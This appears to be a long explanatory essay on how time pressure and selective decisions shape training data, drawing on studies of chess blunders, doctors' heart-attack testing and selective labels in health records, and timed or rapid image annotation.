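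Stronger players blunder less, but the position matters more. Most amateurs have chess ratings between 1000 and 2000, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

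In the three-minute games, the blunder rate climbed steeply as the clock approached zero but barely changed once a player had more than about ten seconds left. Players rated in the 1500s blundered less with 8 to 12 seconds left in one position than with over a minute left in a position whose blunder potential was 0.2 higher. Extra time cut the blunder rate proportionally more for stronger players, and somewhat less in the most dangerous positions.

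To compare the three influences, the researchers trained a program to tell blunders from sound moves in a sample with equal numbers of each, where guessing is right 50% of the time. The program was 75% accurate using only features of the position, 55% using only the two players' ratings, and 53% using only the time left. Adding ratings and time to the position features did not improve accuracy. When the researchers held difficulty constant by looking at 25 common positions one at a time, accuracy was 62% using ratings and 54% using the time left.

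Deadlines may matter more than the low score for time suggests, because every game in the comparison was a three-minute game and the program had no data on how the same players would do with an hour. The blunder rate is also nearly flat when more than ten seconds remain, so the clock helps predict blunders only for moves made in the last few seconds. Measuring difficulty this way also requires an answer key, which most datasets lack.

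If errors depend mainly on the position, many may be systematic. Collecting more games won't remove those, and selecting better players may not either. Anderson and colleagues found several common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In their examples, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so the blunder could not have been a clever gamble. They don't explain why this happens, but a developer who kept only the games of highly rated players would get worse examples of how to play those positions.

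### Why slow moves are worse

Anderson and colleagues found that chess players who think longer about a move blunder more. This held at every level of blunder potential and with any amount of time left on the clock. It also held among players facing exactly the same position, so the difficulty of the board can't be the whole explanation.

The same position can still be easy for a player who has seen the pattern before and hard for one who must work it out. We can use the drift-diffusion model to show the effect on move times if we simplify the decision to a choice between two candidate moves. Suppose half the players recognise the position and gather evidence quickly (drift 2), the other half gather it slowly (drift 0.25), and everyone has an evidence threshold of 1. Those who recognise the position take 0.48 units of time on average and are right 98% of the time. The others take 0.98 units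 and are right 62% of the time. Across the whole group, correct moves take 0.68 units on average and wrong moves take 0.96.

Here, a long think is a sign that the player finds the position hard, but the extra time doesn't cause the mistakes. If the players who don't recognise the position doubled their threshold, they would take even longer, and their accuracy would rise from 62% to 73%. Removing slow moves from a dataset would therefore raise its average quality, but it would mostly remove positions that people find hard, where a model has the most to learn.

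Professionals with plenty of time show the same pattern. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, studied more than 80,000 moves by players rated 2500 or more, in tournament games that gave each player at least two hours. They skipped the first fifteen moves of each game, which professionals often know by heart, and judged the rest with a strong engine. Faster moves were better on average, even after the researchers adjusted for the complexity of the position and for how much better the best move was than the second best.

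Moves were also better when players had more time left, but only among moves that took equally long. This makes sense if players with time to spare spend it on the decisions they find hardest. Simply comparing players who have a lot of time left with players who have little would then mix the benefit of having time with the difficulty of the decisions they spend it on.

### Measuring players against an engine of similar strength

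A very strong engine counts a move as inferior even when no human could have been expected to find a better one. To allow for this, an earlier paper by Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), used a second engine. They limited how far ahead the engine Stockfish could look until it played at a rating of about 2700, similar to the professionals in their data. This weaker engine chose a move in every position the humans had faced, and a much stronger version then evaluated both choices.

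In about 60% of the 106,391 positions, the human and the weaker engine did equally well. When the human had an hour less remaining, their move was 2.5 percentage points more likely to be worse than the engine's and 3.9 points less likely to be better. Among moves that took equally long, an hour less was associated with a 9.4-point higher chance of a worse move. Because the weaker engine faces the same board without a clock, these figures are better evidence of time pressure than a raw count of mistakes.

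Longer thinking was again associated with worse results. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 1.5 percentage point higher chance of doing worse than the engine and a 0.7 point higher chance of doing better. The paper's abstract says that faster decisions depart from the engine's standard more often, but the regression results show that slower decisions do.

This comparison has two limitations. The time players had left wasn't randomly assigned, so a player may have run short because the game was unusually hard for a human, even if it was easy for a computer. Also, a move that the engine marks down isn't always a mistake. Players who were ahead by more than half a pawn were 7.9 percentage points more likely to do worse than the engine, and Zegners and colleagues suggest that they may have been choosing simpler, safer moves. That can be a good choice for someone who only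 needs to win, and a tablebase would not count such a move as a blunder as long as it kept the win.

### Training models with and without a clock

Most chess engines are built to play as well as possible, but some models are built to play as people do, mistakes included. These models serve as practice partners and coaching tools, and they can help detect cheating. The best-known are the Maia models, which are trained on games from the website Lichess to predict the next move. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) reports that Maia's developers discard the rest of a game once either player has less than 30 seconds left. The Maia models are therefore not trained on the moves that the clock affects most.

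Dziwniel and Lu kept those moves and trained two nearly identical models on Lichess games. One received the time limit, both players' remaining time and the pace of recent moves, while the other received zeros in their place. On about 1.5 million later moves, the model with clock data predicted the human's choice 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the model without it. The gap grew from 0.6 percentage points when players had more than half their starting time to 2.5 points when they had less than 5%, or nine seconds in a three-minute game.

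The researchers then compared the quality of the moves in 329,000 positions, measured by how many centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) each move fell short of the engine's best. Human moves lost 60 centipawns on average when players had plenty of time and 136 when they had less than 5% of it left. With that little time, the clock-aware model's moves were 1.4 centipawns worse than the humans', a difference small enough to be chance, while the clock-blind model's were 14.9 centipawns better. But when there was plenty of time, the clock-blind model played worse than the humans.

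Suppose that players blunder in a certain position 5% of the time when they have time to think and 30% of the time in a time scramble, and that a fifth of the training examples come from scrambles. A model trained without clock times will learn a blunder rate of 10% for that position. This is too low for players in a scramble and twice the true rate for everyone else, because the model averages hurried and unhurried play together.

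In another test, Dziwniel and Lu kept the board the same and changed the clock. They used 183,426 positions in which the human really had been short of time. The table gives the results for players with less than 5% of their time left.

| Who chose the move | Time information given to the model | Blunder rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | – | 11.6% |
| Clock-aware model | Real | 11.4% |
| Clock-blind model | None | 9.5% |
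| Clock-aware model | Changed to show plenty of time | 9.0% |

Telling the model that it had plenty of time removed about a fifth of its blunders. In a separate sample, its blunder rate rose steadily from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the time left. The model has learned to play worse when the clock is low, not just in the kinds of position where players tend to be short of time.

It is harder to infer from this how much worse a *person* plays for lack of time. The model learned from ordinary games, in which the players who run short of time in a given position may be the ones who find that position difficult. Dziwniel and Lu say that their results describe models, not human behaviour. The figures on move quality and blunders also come from a single training run for each model, although the gain in prediction accuracy reappeared in three shorter pairs of runs.

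### Where the blunders go

A model given the clock time can still leave out most blunders, depending on how its developer uses it. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) trained a small clock-aware model on 117 million rapid games, which last roughly 8 to 25 minutes. Adding clock information raised the share of human moves it predicted correctly from 52.9% to 55.2%, with similar gains for weak and strong players. But Tarun Kumar S reports that the model "systematically" underpredicts blunders, and explains that because blunders are rare, they carry little weight in training and the model favours sensible moves.

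Rarity alone shouldn't make a model miss blunders. If 10% of players blunder in a position, a model with enough examples can learn that the chance is 10%. The blunders disappear when the developer looks only at the model's most probable move, because the other 90% of players may well agree on a sound one. Even a model with perfect percentages would then never blunder in such positions. Dziwniel and Lu instead sampled moves from the model's probabilities, which allowed their clock-aware model to match the human blunder rate.

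Developers disagree about which hurried moves belong in the data. Tarun Kumar S left out games faster than rapid because extreme time pressure changes how people choose. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained their model, Allie, on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. When they tested how well Allie predicted human moves, they skipped those made with under 30 seconds left, to avoid "random moves". But Dziwniel and Lu's clock-aware model predicted 59% of the moves they collected from severe time trouble, compared with 55% of moves made with plenty of time, so the hurried moves were far from random. This may be partly because players tend to run short of time late in the game, when they have fewer sensible moves to choose from.

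Zhang, Jacob and colleagues remark that people play the vast majority of online chess games at fast time limits, which makes careful play harder to model. Anyone who gathers chess data in bulk will therefore get mostly hurried decisions, unless they deliberately select slower games.

### How a model can outplay the people it learned from

A chess model can play better than the best of the players whose games it was trained on, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call transcendence. In *Transcendence*, they trained models on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw only the text of the games, not a picture of the board or the players' ratings. With the right setting, the models trained on games capped at 1000 and 1300 played at around 1500.

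The setting is the temperature, T, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable moves. If the model has learned the probability p for a move, the usual rule is

adjusted probability = p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all moves)

At T = 1, the move probabilities stay the same. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling them all to sum to 1, which has the same effect as doubling β. As T approaches zero, the model always plays its most probable move.

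At T = 1, a model that has learned its data perfectly can't beat the best player in it. The model in effect copies a randomly chosen player on each move, so its expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best one. (The proof assumes that all the players contribute equally to every kind of position.) Near T = 0, the model plays the players' most common choice, which removes random errors as a vote would.

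Lowering the temperature of the model capped at 1000 from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched the engine's first choice from 23% to 30%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. These results are consistent with most moves being harmless and a few blunders deciding the game.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that its data were not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but players rated 1500 may share the misunderstandings that keep them from reaching 2000. To support this explanation, they show that players' moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating caps. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from three datasets and covers only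 positions that many players had reached. None of the models got far beyond a rating of 1500, so a limit in the models themselves could also explain the result.

The outcome of the vote depends on whether the players who go wrong choose the same wrong move. The table shows three invented positions, each with one sound move.

| What the players do | Blunder rate at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | Near T = 0 |
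|---|---|---|---|
| 40% choose the same wrong move | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 60% blunder, spread evenly over three wrong moves | 60% | 43% | 0% |
| 60% choose the same wrong move | 60% | 69% | 100% |

The last row follows from squaring the two probabilities and normalizing: 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52, or about 69%. Because most players chose the same wrong move, each reduction in temperature makes the model more likely to repeat it. In the middle row just as many players blunder, but they split evenly among three wrong moves, so the sound move is still the most common choice, at 40% against 20% for each wrong one.

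So a high blunder rate need not spoil the vote. The most dangerous position considered above with the formula from Anderson and colleagues has 19 blunders among 20 moves, and 56% of amateurs go wrong in it. The formula treats all 19 blunders as equally tempting, so each attracts only about 3% of players, while the sound move attracts 44%. Halving the temperature would cut the blunder rate to 8%. Real players' blunders are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because some wrong moves look much more natural than others.

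Choosing the most common move also can't supply analysis that few of the players did. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie performed at a rating of 2136 when it drew its moves at random from the learned probabilities, and 2260 when it always played the most probable move. When Zhang, Jacob and colleagues let it search ahead, with more search in positions where people would think longer, it performed at 2528.

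Time pressure can change which move most players choose, and therefore which move a model trained on their games plays at a very low temperature. For example, a natural-looking but wrong move might attract 35% of players who have time to check it and 60% of those who don't. If half the examples come from hurried players, 47.5% of the recorded choices are wrong, and a model trained without clock times plays the sound move. If four-fifths come from hurried players, 55% are wrong, and the model blunders every time. A model trained with clock times could still learn that only 35% of unhurried players choose the wrong move, and play the sound one when its input indicates plenty of time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues varied the players' ratings but not their time limits, so their experiments don't show how often time pressure leads a majority of real players to choose the same wrong move.

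## Doctors' decisions recorded in health records

Hospital records contain a test result only if somebody ordered the test. When a doctor decides not to test a patient for a heart attack, nobody can look up afterwards what the test would have found. Developers still train medical models on these records, which hold millions of decisions that doctors made with limited time and incomplete information.

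### Who gets tested for a heart attack

A heart attack here means a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. Emergency doctors have two quick, cheap checks: an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a component of heart muscle that enters the blood when muscle cells die. Neither can confirm a blockage. To confirm one, a cardiologist has to pass an instrument into the arteries and inject dye, sometimes after a stress test that makes the heart work harder. These tests cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and the dye procedure can cause kidney failure or a stroke, but a missed blockage can be fatal.

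Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered an expensive test for blockages after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then had a blockage treated, which the researchers counted as a positive test. They trained a model on data from some of the patients to predict positive tests from 16,405 pieces of information available on arrival, such as age, main symptom and past laboratory results, and then applied it to the remaining patients.

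Doctors tested many patients who were predictably unlikely to benefit. Among tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk, 1% had a positive test, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. On average, testing cost about $90,000 per year of life saved, well under the $150,000 that health economists commonly treat as the limit of good value. But it cost $1.35 million per year of life saved in the lowest-risk fifth, and 62% of all tests were over the limit.

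### Judging the patients nobody tested

Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the model's highest-risk group. That could mean they missed many heart attacks, or that they had information the model lacked. If the model's predictions were right, 2,738 of the high-risk untested patients would have had a positive test, about ten times the number of positive tests that doctors recorded. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added ECG readings, which the doctors had seen but the original model did not include, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients with an ECG, including all of the highest-risk untested patients.

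So the researchers counted late heart attack diagnoses, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths among untested patients over the next 30 days. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the chance of such an event is above 2%. Only 1.1% of all eligible untested patients had one, so doctors were right not to test most of them. In the two highest-risk groups, which made up about 1% of untested patients, 8.3% had one.

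Doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in many of the high-risk patients who had neither an ECG nor one of the expensive tests. Of these patients, 4.3% had an event within 30 days. If the doctors had seen the danger but thought the patients too frail for treatment, they would normally still have ordered an ECG, which is harmless and helps them choose medicines.

The strongest evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some of the hospital's triage teams sent more patients towards testing than others, and which team a patient met depended on when they arrived. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points (roughly a third) less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least. Patients overall did no better on the shifts that tested most.

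This comparison supports a causal reading if the teams affected survival only through testing and equally sick patients arrived on each shift. Patients' age, sex, income and risk factors were similar across shifts, and their predicted risk differed only slightly. The number of patients doctors missed is harder to estimate. Depending on the assumptions, testing them would take from 16% to almost 100% more tests than doctors already perform. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found both kinds of error in a national sample of 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients, though those records lacked ECGs and laboratory results.

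### A simple picture of risk

To find out why doctors make these errors, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of models to predict the test's outcome, each using more variables than the last. The model that best predicted test results used 224 variables, while the one that best matched doctors' decisions used only 49. The extra variables helped predict who had a blockage but not whom doctors tested. Doctors gave roughly the right weight to most of the 49 variables, so their errors seem to come mainly from leaving out many small clues.

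Ignoring clues worked well for the take-the-best rule in Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein's prediction problems. It works less well here, perhaps because a model can use thousands of past test results to estimate how much weight each of many small clues should get.

Doctors also give too much weight to some of the clues they do use. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. Other symptoms that are more common in people with a blockage than in people without one also made testing more likely, to varying degrees. Once the researchers accounted for these typical symptoms, symptoms in general had little further effect. Doctors seem to respond to how closely a patient's symptoms match a textbook heart attack, and to neglect less vivid information such as old laboratory results.

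Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this part of their work exploratory. A doctor may learn something unrecorded from the way a patient describes chest pain, and that may justify some of the extra tests. But if the errors are real, they are probably systematic, because doctors learn the same typical symptoms from the same textbooks.

### Time of day, staffing and tiredness

Other studies have looked more directly at time and workload than the heart-attack study, which did not measure how long doctors had for each patient. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues (2014) examined about 22,000 primary care visits for respiratory infections, many of which don't need antibiotics. The odds that a doctor prescribed them were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. Esther Hsiang and colleagues (2019) found that doctors ordered breast cancer screening for 64% of eligible patients seen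 at 8 a.m. and 48% of those seen at 5 p.m. The figures for colorectal cancer screening were 37% and 23%.

Neither study assigned patients to appointment times at random. People who come after work may be healthier, or less interested in screening, than those who come in the morning. Doctors also get more tired over the same hours in which they fall behind schedule, so these studies can't separate the effects of tiredness from those of running late.

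A study of emergency doctors by the economist David Chan (2018) gives better evidence that time pressure itself matters. Because shifts ended at different hours, he could separate the effect of a shift ending from that of the time of day. Doctors spent less time on patients they took on near the end of a shift, and treating those patients cost more. Doctors can order more tests or admit a patient to a ward instead of thinking the case through.

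When hospitals have less capacity to test, doctors cut useful tests as well as the least useful ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that patients at every level of risk get fewer heart tests if they arrive just before a weekend, when hospitals have fewer staff. They consider their comparison between shifts stronger, and it showed a similar pattern. Doctors tested 3.0% of the lowest-risk patients and 32.3% of the highest-risk patients on the shifts with the most testing, compared with 0.4% and 5.8% on the shifts with the least.

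The evidence on tiredness is more mixed. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, compared emergency doctors who had worked at least five of the past seven days with doctors on their first shift in a week. The two groups saw very similar patients, so the comparison is close to a randomized one. The number of days worked had no detectable effect on the share of heart tests that came back positive.

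The researchers then trained a model to recognise notes written by the busier doctors, hoping to measure tiredness more directly than a work schedule can. The published version, *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), reports that heart tests were 19% less likely to be positive for each standard deviation increase in the tiredness score. But the score varies from note to note within a shift, so it may partly reflect the patient. In the 2023 version, notes about Black and Hispanic patients scored higher than notes about white patients.

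The score also depends heavily on how predictable the wording is. Notes written by language models scored 74% higher than doctors' notes, even though language models don't get tired. A doctor may write a predictable note because they are tired, because they find the case routine or because they gave the patient little thought. The link between the score and poor testing is interesting in each case, but it isn't clear evidence that tiredness caused the poor testing.

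### How a missing test becomes a wrong label

To train a model to recognise heart attacks, a developer needs examples of people who had one and people who didn't. The simplest approach, counting everyone without a recorded diagnosis as healthy, groups patients who tested negative with patients who were never tested. Computer scientists and economists call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions select which cases have a known answer.

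The table shows an invented example with two groups of patients. The tests make no errors, and doctors choose at random whom to test within each group.

| | Chest pain, few other risks | No chest pain, many small risks |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a blockage | 50 | 100 |
| Patients tested | 600 | 100 |
| Blockages found | 30 | 10 |
| Recorded diagnoses per patient | 3% | 1% |
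| Blockages found per test | 5% | 10% |

People in the second group are twice as likely to be ill as people in the first, but a model trained on recorded diagnoses will rate their risk at a third of the first group's, because doctors rarely test them. If the hospital uses these ratings to decide whom to test, it will test even fewer people in the second group and find even fewer blockages, so their risk will look lower still in the next round of training data. Adding more records like these won't fix the problem, because they will also miss illness in patients who weren't tested.

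Training only on tested patients gives the right answer in this example, as the last row shows. It gives the wrong answer if doctors choose whom to test using information that isn't in the record. Suppose they pick the 100 people in the second group who look most ill, and find 30 blockages instead of 10. The model will learn a risk of 30% for the whole group and predict 270 blockages among the 900 untested patients, when there are 70. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's implausible figure of 2,738 positive tests probably arose in the same way.

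Time pressure can affect the labels in this way too. Hsiang and colleagues' figures imply that screening would find about a quarter fewer breast cancers among 5 p.m. patients than among morning patients, assuming that cancer is equally common in both groups and that equal shares of both complete the screening their doctors order. A model trained on these diagnoses, with appointment time as an input, would predict a lower cancer risk for late-afternoon patients even though their actual risk is the same.

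Developers can make the problem worse by keeping only patients with plenty of data. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with severe, life-threatening illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients did. A rule that requires many laboratory results therefore selects sick people, and a model trained on them may perform poorly on healthier people.

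### When a test's timing predicts more than its result

A doctor's decision to order a test can provide information about a patient's health. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year to predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, knowing that a doctor had ordered the test helped to predict survival, whatever the result. Most of these orders were associated with a higher risk of death, but some, such as orders for cholesterol tests, were associated with a lower one because doctors order them at routine check-ups.

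The researchers then compared a test's result with its timing as predictors. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. At least one of the two improved predictions for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). The white blood cell count, which can rise or fall sharply in illness, is a striking example.

| Time of test | White cell count | Alive three years later |
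|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 p.m. | Low | 93.0% |
| 4 p.m. | High | 91.4% |

Patients with a normal test result at 4 a.m. did worse than patients with an abnormal one at 4 p.m., because doctors generally see only sick people in the middle of the night. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the difference. The pattern doesn't hold for every test, since the result of a troponin test predicted survival better than its timing did.

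Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models, with only age, sex, race and one kind of test. A model with a patient's full history would probably gain less from knowing the hour. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day, so doctors' behaviour may not explain the whole effect. Researchers can also mistake the effects of staff behaviour for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily pattern in critically ill patients' blood sugar that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

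The timing of a test is useful for predicting deaths because it reflects what the doctor saw and suspected. It is much less useful in a model meant to help that doctor decide whom to test. The model's predictions would partly reflect what the doctor already suspected, and would add little when the doctor suspects nothing. The model could also fail at a hospital with different routines. Many hospitals draw blood from all their patients early in the morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds, so a 4 a.m. test there may mean very little.

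Some newer models take account of how doctors' decisions shape health records. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model trained on up to 39 laboratory measurements per patient. Its developers list tests ordered on suspicion among the main sources of bias, and separately measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to the predictions. A hospital can use this measurement to see how far the model relies on its doctors' past behaviour, but the results of tests that nobody ordered are still missing.

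### Training on what happened later

One remedy is to train on later outcomes instead of doctors' diagnoses. Suppose that, in the invented example, half of the undetected blockages lead to an emergency within a month and nothing else causes one. In the chest-pain group, 20 of the 400 untested patients have undetected blockages, which lead to 10 emergencies, or 2.5%. In the other group, 90 of the 900 untested patients have them, which lead to 45 emergencies, or 5%, so this group now correctly appears twice as risky.

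This depends on the hospital finding out about the emergencies. If two-thirds of the emergencies in the second group are treated at another hospital, the first hospital will record only 15, or 1.7%, and the chest-pain group will wrongly look riskier again. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had the same problem. They could see later heart problems only in patients who came back to the same health system, though they found deaths by linking their records to a national register. Missing events could mislead a model if some groups return less often than others, but they don't undermine Mullainathan and Obermeyer's claim that doctors missed high-risk patients, since the true rates can only be higher.

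Health records can omit even deaths. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared the deaths recorded in a database of people with advanced lung cancer against a more complete source. The missing deaths made median survival look 2.5% to 8.1% longer than it was. Among patients whose deaths were missing, 74% had their last recorded activity within four months of dying. A model trained on data that counted them as survivors would learn to predict survival for some of the sickest patients.

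Good treatment also makes recorded outcomes a misleading measure of risk. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a model that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma had received such intensive care that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. In the heart-attack study, the researchers reduced this problem by using test results for tested patients and later events only for untested patients.

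Even when outcomes show that doctors too often overlook a certain group, they can't fully settle whether a doctor or a model is right about a particular patient in it, because the doctor may have had good reasons not to test that person. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore suggest giving doctors the model's prediction to combine with what they can see for themselves, rather than testing everyone with a high predicted risk.

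The most reliable way to find out whether a model helps is an experiment in which some hospitals use it and others don't. *Machine-Learning for Phenotyping and Prognostication of Myocardial Infarction and Injury* describes a planned randomised trial of this kind, which will measure patients' health as well as costs. Its models are for emergency patients whom doctors already suspect of having a heart attack, so the trial may reveal little about patients whom doctors never suspect.

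## Labels given within a time limit or corrected from a suggestion

Developers commonly save money on annotators' time in two ways. They can make annotators work faster, or they can use pre-annotation, in which a machine suggests a label and the annotator accepts or corrects it. Both cause mistakes, and how a developer can repair them depends on how many annotators make the same ones.

### Limiting how long people see an image

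Requesters on crowd-work websites usually pay a flat amount per task, so slow workers earn less per hour than fast ones. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025) proposed time limits so that everyone would spend the same time on a task and earn the same hourly rate. They tested how a limit affects the labels by asking 30 people to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds.

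The participants first studied 50 examples of each breed and had to identify 27 out of 30 dogs correctly with no time limit. They then labelled 250 new photographs. Ten people saw each photograph for a tenth of a second, ten for one second and ten for 2.5 seconds. A rapid series of other images followed each photograph to stop participants from studying its afterimage. They could then take as long as they liked to choose a breed.

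| Viewing time | Accuracy | Accuracy on small or distant dogs | Images with a consensus label | Accuracy of consensus labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 88.3% | 68.8% | 161 of 250 | 99.6% |
| 1 second | 97.8% | 95.0% | 212 of 250 | 99.95% |
| 2.5 seconds | 96.0% | 88.1% | 203 of 250 | 100% |

The overall accuracy figures count two similar terrier breeds as one. The 2.5-second group did slightly worse than the one-second group. Lim and colleagues suggest that its members got bored, because nobody could answer until the photograph disappeared. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

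The experiment had no group without a time limit, so the researchers compared its results with CIFAR-10H, an older dataset in which people sorted small pictures into broad categories, such as frogs and trucks, at their own pace. The one-second group was about as accurate as those people, but the tasks were too different to show that a one-second limit doesn't reduce accuracy. Most people in CIFAR-10H took longer on the pictures they got wrong, just as chess players think longest about their worst moves.

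For the consensus labels, the researchers drew three participants at random and kept an image only if two-thirds of them chose the same breed. In practice all three probably had to agree, because only 161 images passed. If each person were right 88% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three would be right on 96% of images, which is far more than 161.

The consensus labels were almost always right, but in the fastest group 36% of the images got no consensus label. Lim and colleagues suggest giving such images more time or more annotators. A developer who dropped them instead would have very accurate labels but too few of the dogs that people find hard to recognise at a glance. The researchers measured only the labels, so they don't show how dropping the images would affect a model trained on the rest.

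They also conclude that workers prefer shorter limits, because people in the fastest group reported the most positive feelings relative to negative ones. This evidence is weak. Each person experienced only one limit, and the questionnaire asked how they generally feel. The paper reports a test statistic of about 737, but the highest possible value for 30 people is 29. In the workers' comments, six of the ten people in the fastest group complained that they had too little time, while four of the ten in the slowest group wanted to go faster.

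### Quick and careful labelling

In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles*, Chang, Yang and Igarashi (2022) collected labels and then trained models on them. They hired 24 Japanese office workers through a company, and each labelled 100 images of handwritten digits, 100 of clothing and 100 of handwritten Japanese characters that even Japanese readers find hard to read. Half were told to answer as quickly as possible, with a timer that reminded them after five seconds, and the other half were told to take as long as they needed.

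| Images | Time per 100 images (quick / careful) | Correct labels (quick / careful) | Accuracy of trained model (quick / careful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 min 23 s / 4 min 42 s | 97.6% / 97.6% | 92.4% / 92.5% |
| Clothing | 5 min 6 s / 6 min 58 s | 72.1% / 76.8% | 67.9% / 72.7% |
| Japanese characters | 5 min 37 s / 10 min 13 s | 58.1% / 60.1% | 43.4% / 43.5% |

Taking more care clearly helped only with the clothing. The drift-diffusion model predicts roughly this pattern, since a quick look is enough when the evidence is strong, and more time adds little when there is hardly any. With the characters, the careful group took 82% more time and did two percentage points better, a difference that could be chance.

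The last column is for a support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm. Two other simple algorithms gained 2.2 and 4.1 points from careful labels on the clothing images but did not noticeably improve on the others. On clothing, 57 extra correct labels out of 1,200 improved all three models by a few points. These are small models, each trained on a single set of labels, and the gain may differ in size for a large neural network.

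The careful group also earned one and a half times as much, so better pay may explain part of its advantage. For the same money, a developer could have bought 50% more quick labels. Chang and colleagues didn't test whether this larger set would have produced a better model.

The careful group's advantage on clothing appeared only in the second half of the task. On the first 50 images, the quick group got 73.2% right and the careful group 73.7%. On the last 50, the quick group got 71.0% and the careful group 80.0%, even though the careful group was working much faster by then. Perhaps studying the early images closely taught them to tell the categories apart. If so, a developer who compares the two approaches in a very short trial will underestimate how much care improves accuracy.

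### Correcting very fast labels

Crowd workers often check even easy items slowly because platforms punish mistakes, for example by refusing to pay. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) told workers to expect mistakes and showed them images much too fast to label reliably. They then used statistics to work out which images the workers had meant.

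1. Images go past at ten per second, and the worker presses a key on seeing, say, a dog. By then, several more images have appeared.
2. The researchers measure this delay using images whose correct labels they already know. In their tests it averaged 378 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 92.
3. For each key press, they divide the credit among the recent images according to a bell curve centred on the average delay. Suppose a worker presses the key 400 milliseconds after a dog appears. The dog gets about 42% of the credit, the image after it 30%, the image before it 18%, and images further away share the rest.
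4. Every worker sees the same images in a different random order, and the researchers add up the credit. If five workers react to the dog in this way, it collects 2.1 points. The image that came after it in one worker's sequence gets 0.3 points from that worker but probably very little from the others, because it had different neighbours in their sequences.
5. Images with totals above a threshold get the label "dog". A higher threshold produces fewer false labels but misses more dogs.

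The researchers also start with an estimate of how likely each image is to show a dog. For image tasks, this estimate came from a classifier trained on a small set of known examples.

In the ordinary method, three workers each spent 1.7 seconds per image, or 5.1 seconds in total. In the fast method, five workers spent a total of half a second per image. With both methods, 97% of the labelled images showed what the workers were looking for. But workers using the fast method found only 81% of the images they should have found, compared with 96% for the ordinary method. Using ten workers closed this gap and was still about five times as fast as the ordinary method.

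The method works better for some tasks than others. Five workers found 94% of the dogs but only 74% of the pictures of people eating breakfast. Some workers reacted to bowls of cereal and others to eggs. They missed different pictures, so adding workers helps with this task. When Krishna and colleagues asked people to press the key for images *without* a dog, people found only 31% of those images at full speed.

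Each worker sees the images in a different random order, so the errors caused by delay fall on different images and largely cancel. Random ordering doesn't help with images that most people fail to recognise in a tenth of a second. Of the images that workers missed, 72% were unusual examples of their category. Krishna and colleagues warn that a dog dataset made this way might have plenty of Labradors but few otterhounds. They don't report what share of all the images were unusual, so it's hard to judge how strong this effect is.

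Pooling can widen such a gap. Suppose each worker notices a typical dog 70% of the time and an otterhound 15% of the time, and an image gets the label if at least two of five workers press the key. The panel will then find 97% of typical dogs but only 16% of otterhounds. If otterhounds make up 10% of the dogs in the original collection, they will make up 2% of the labelled ones.

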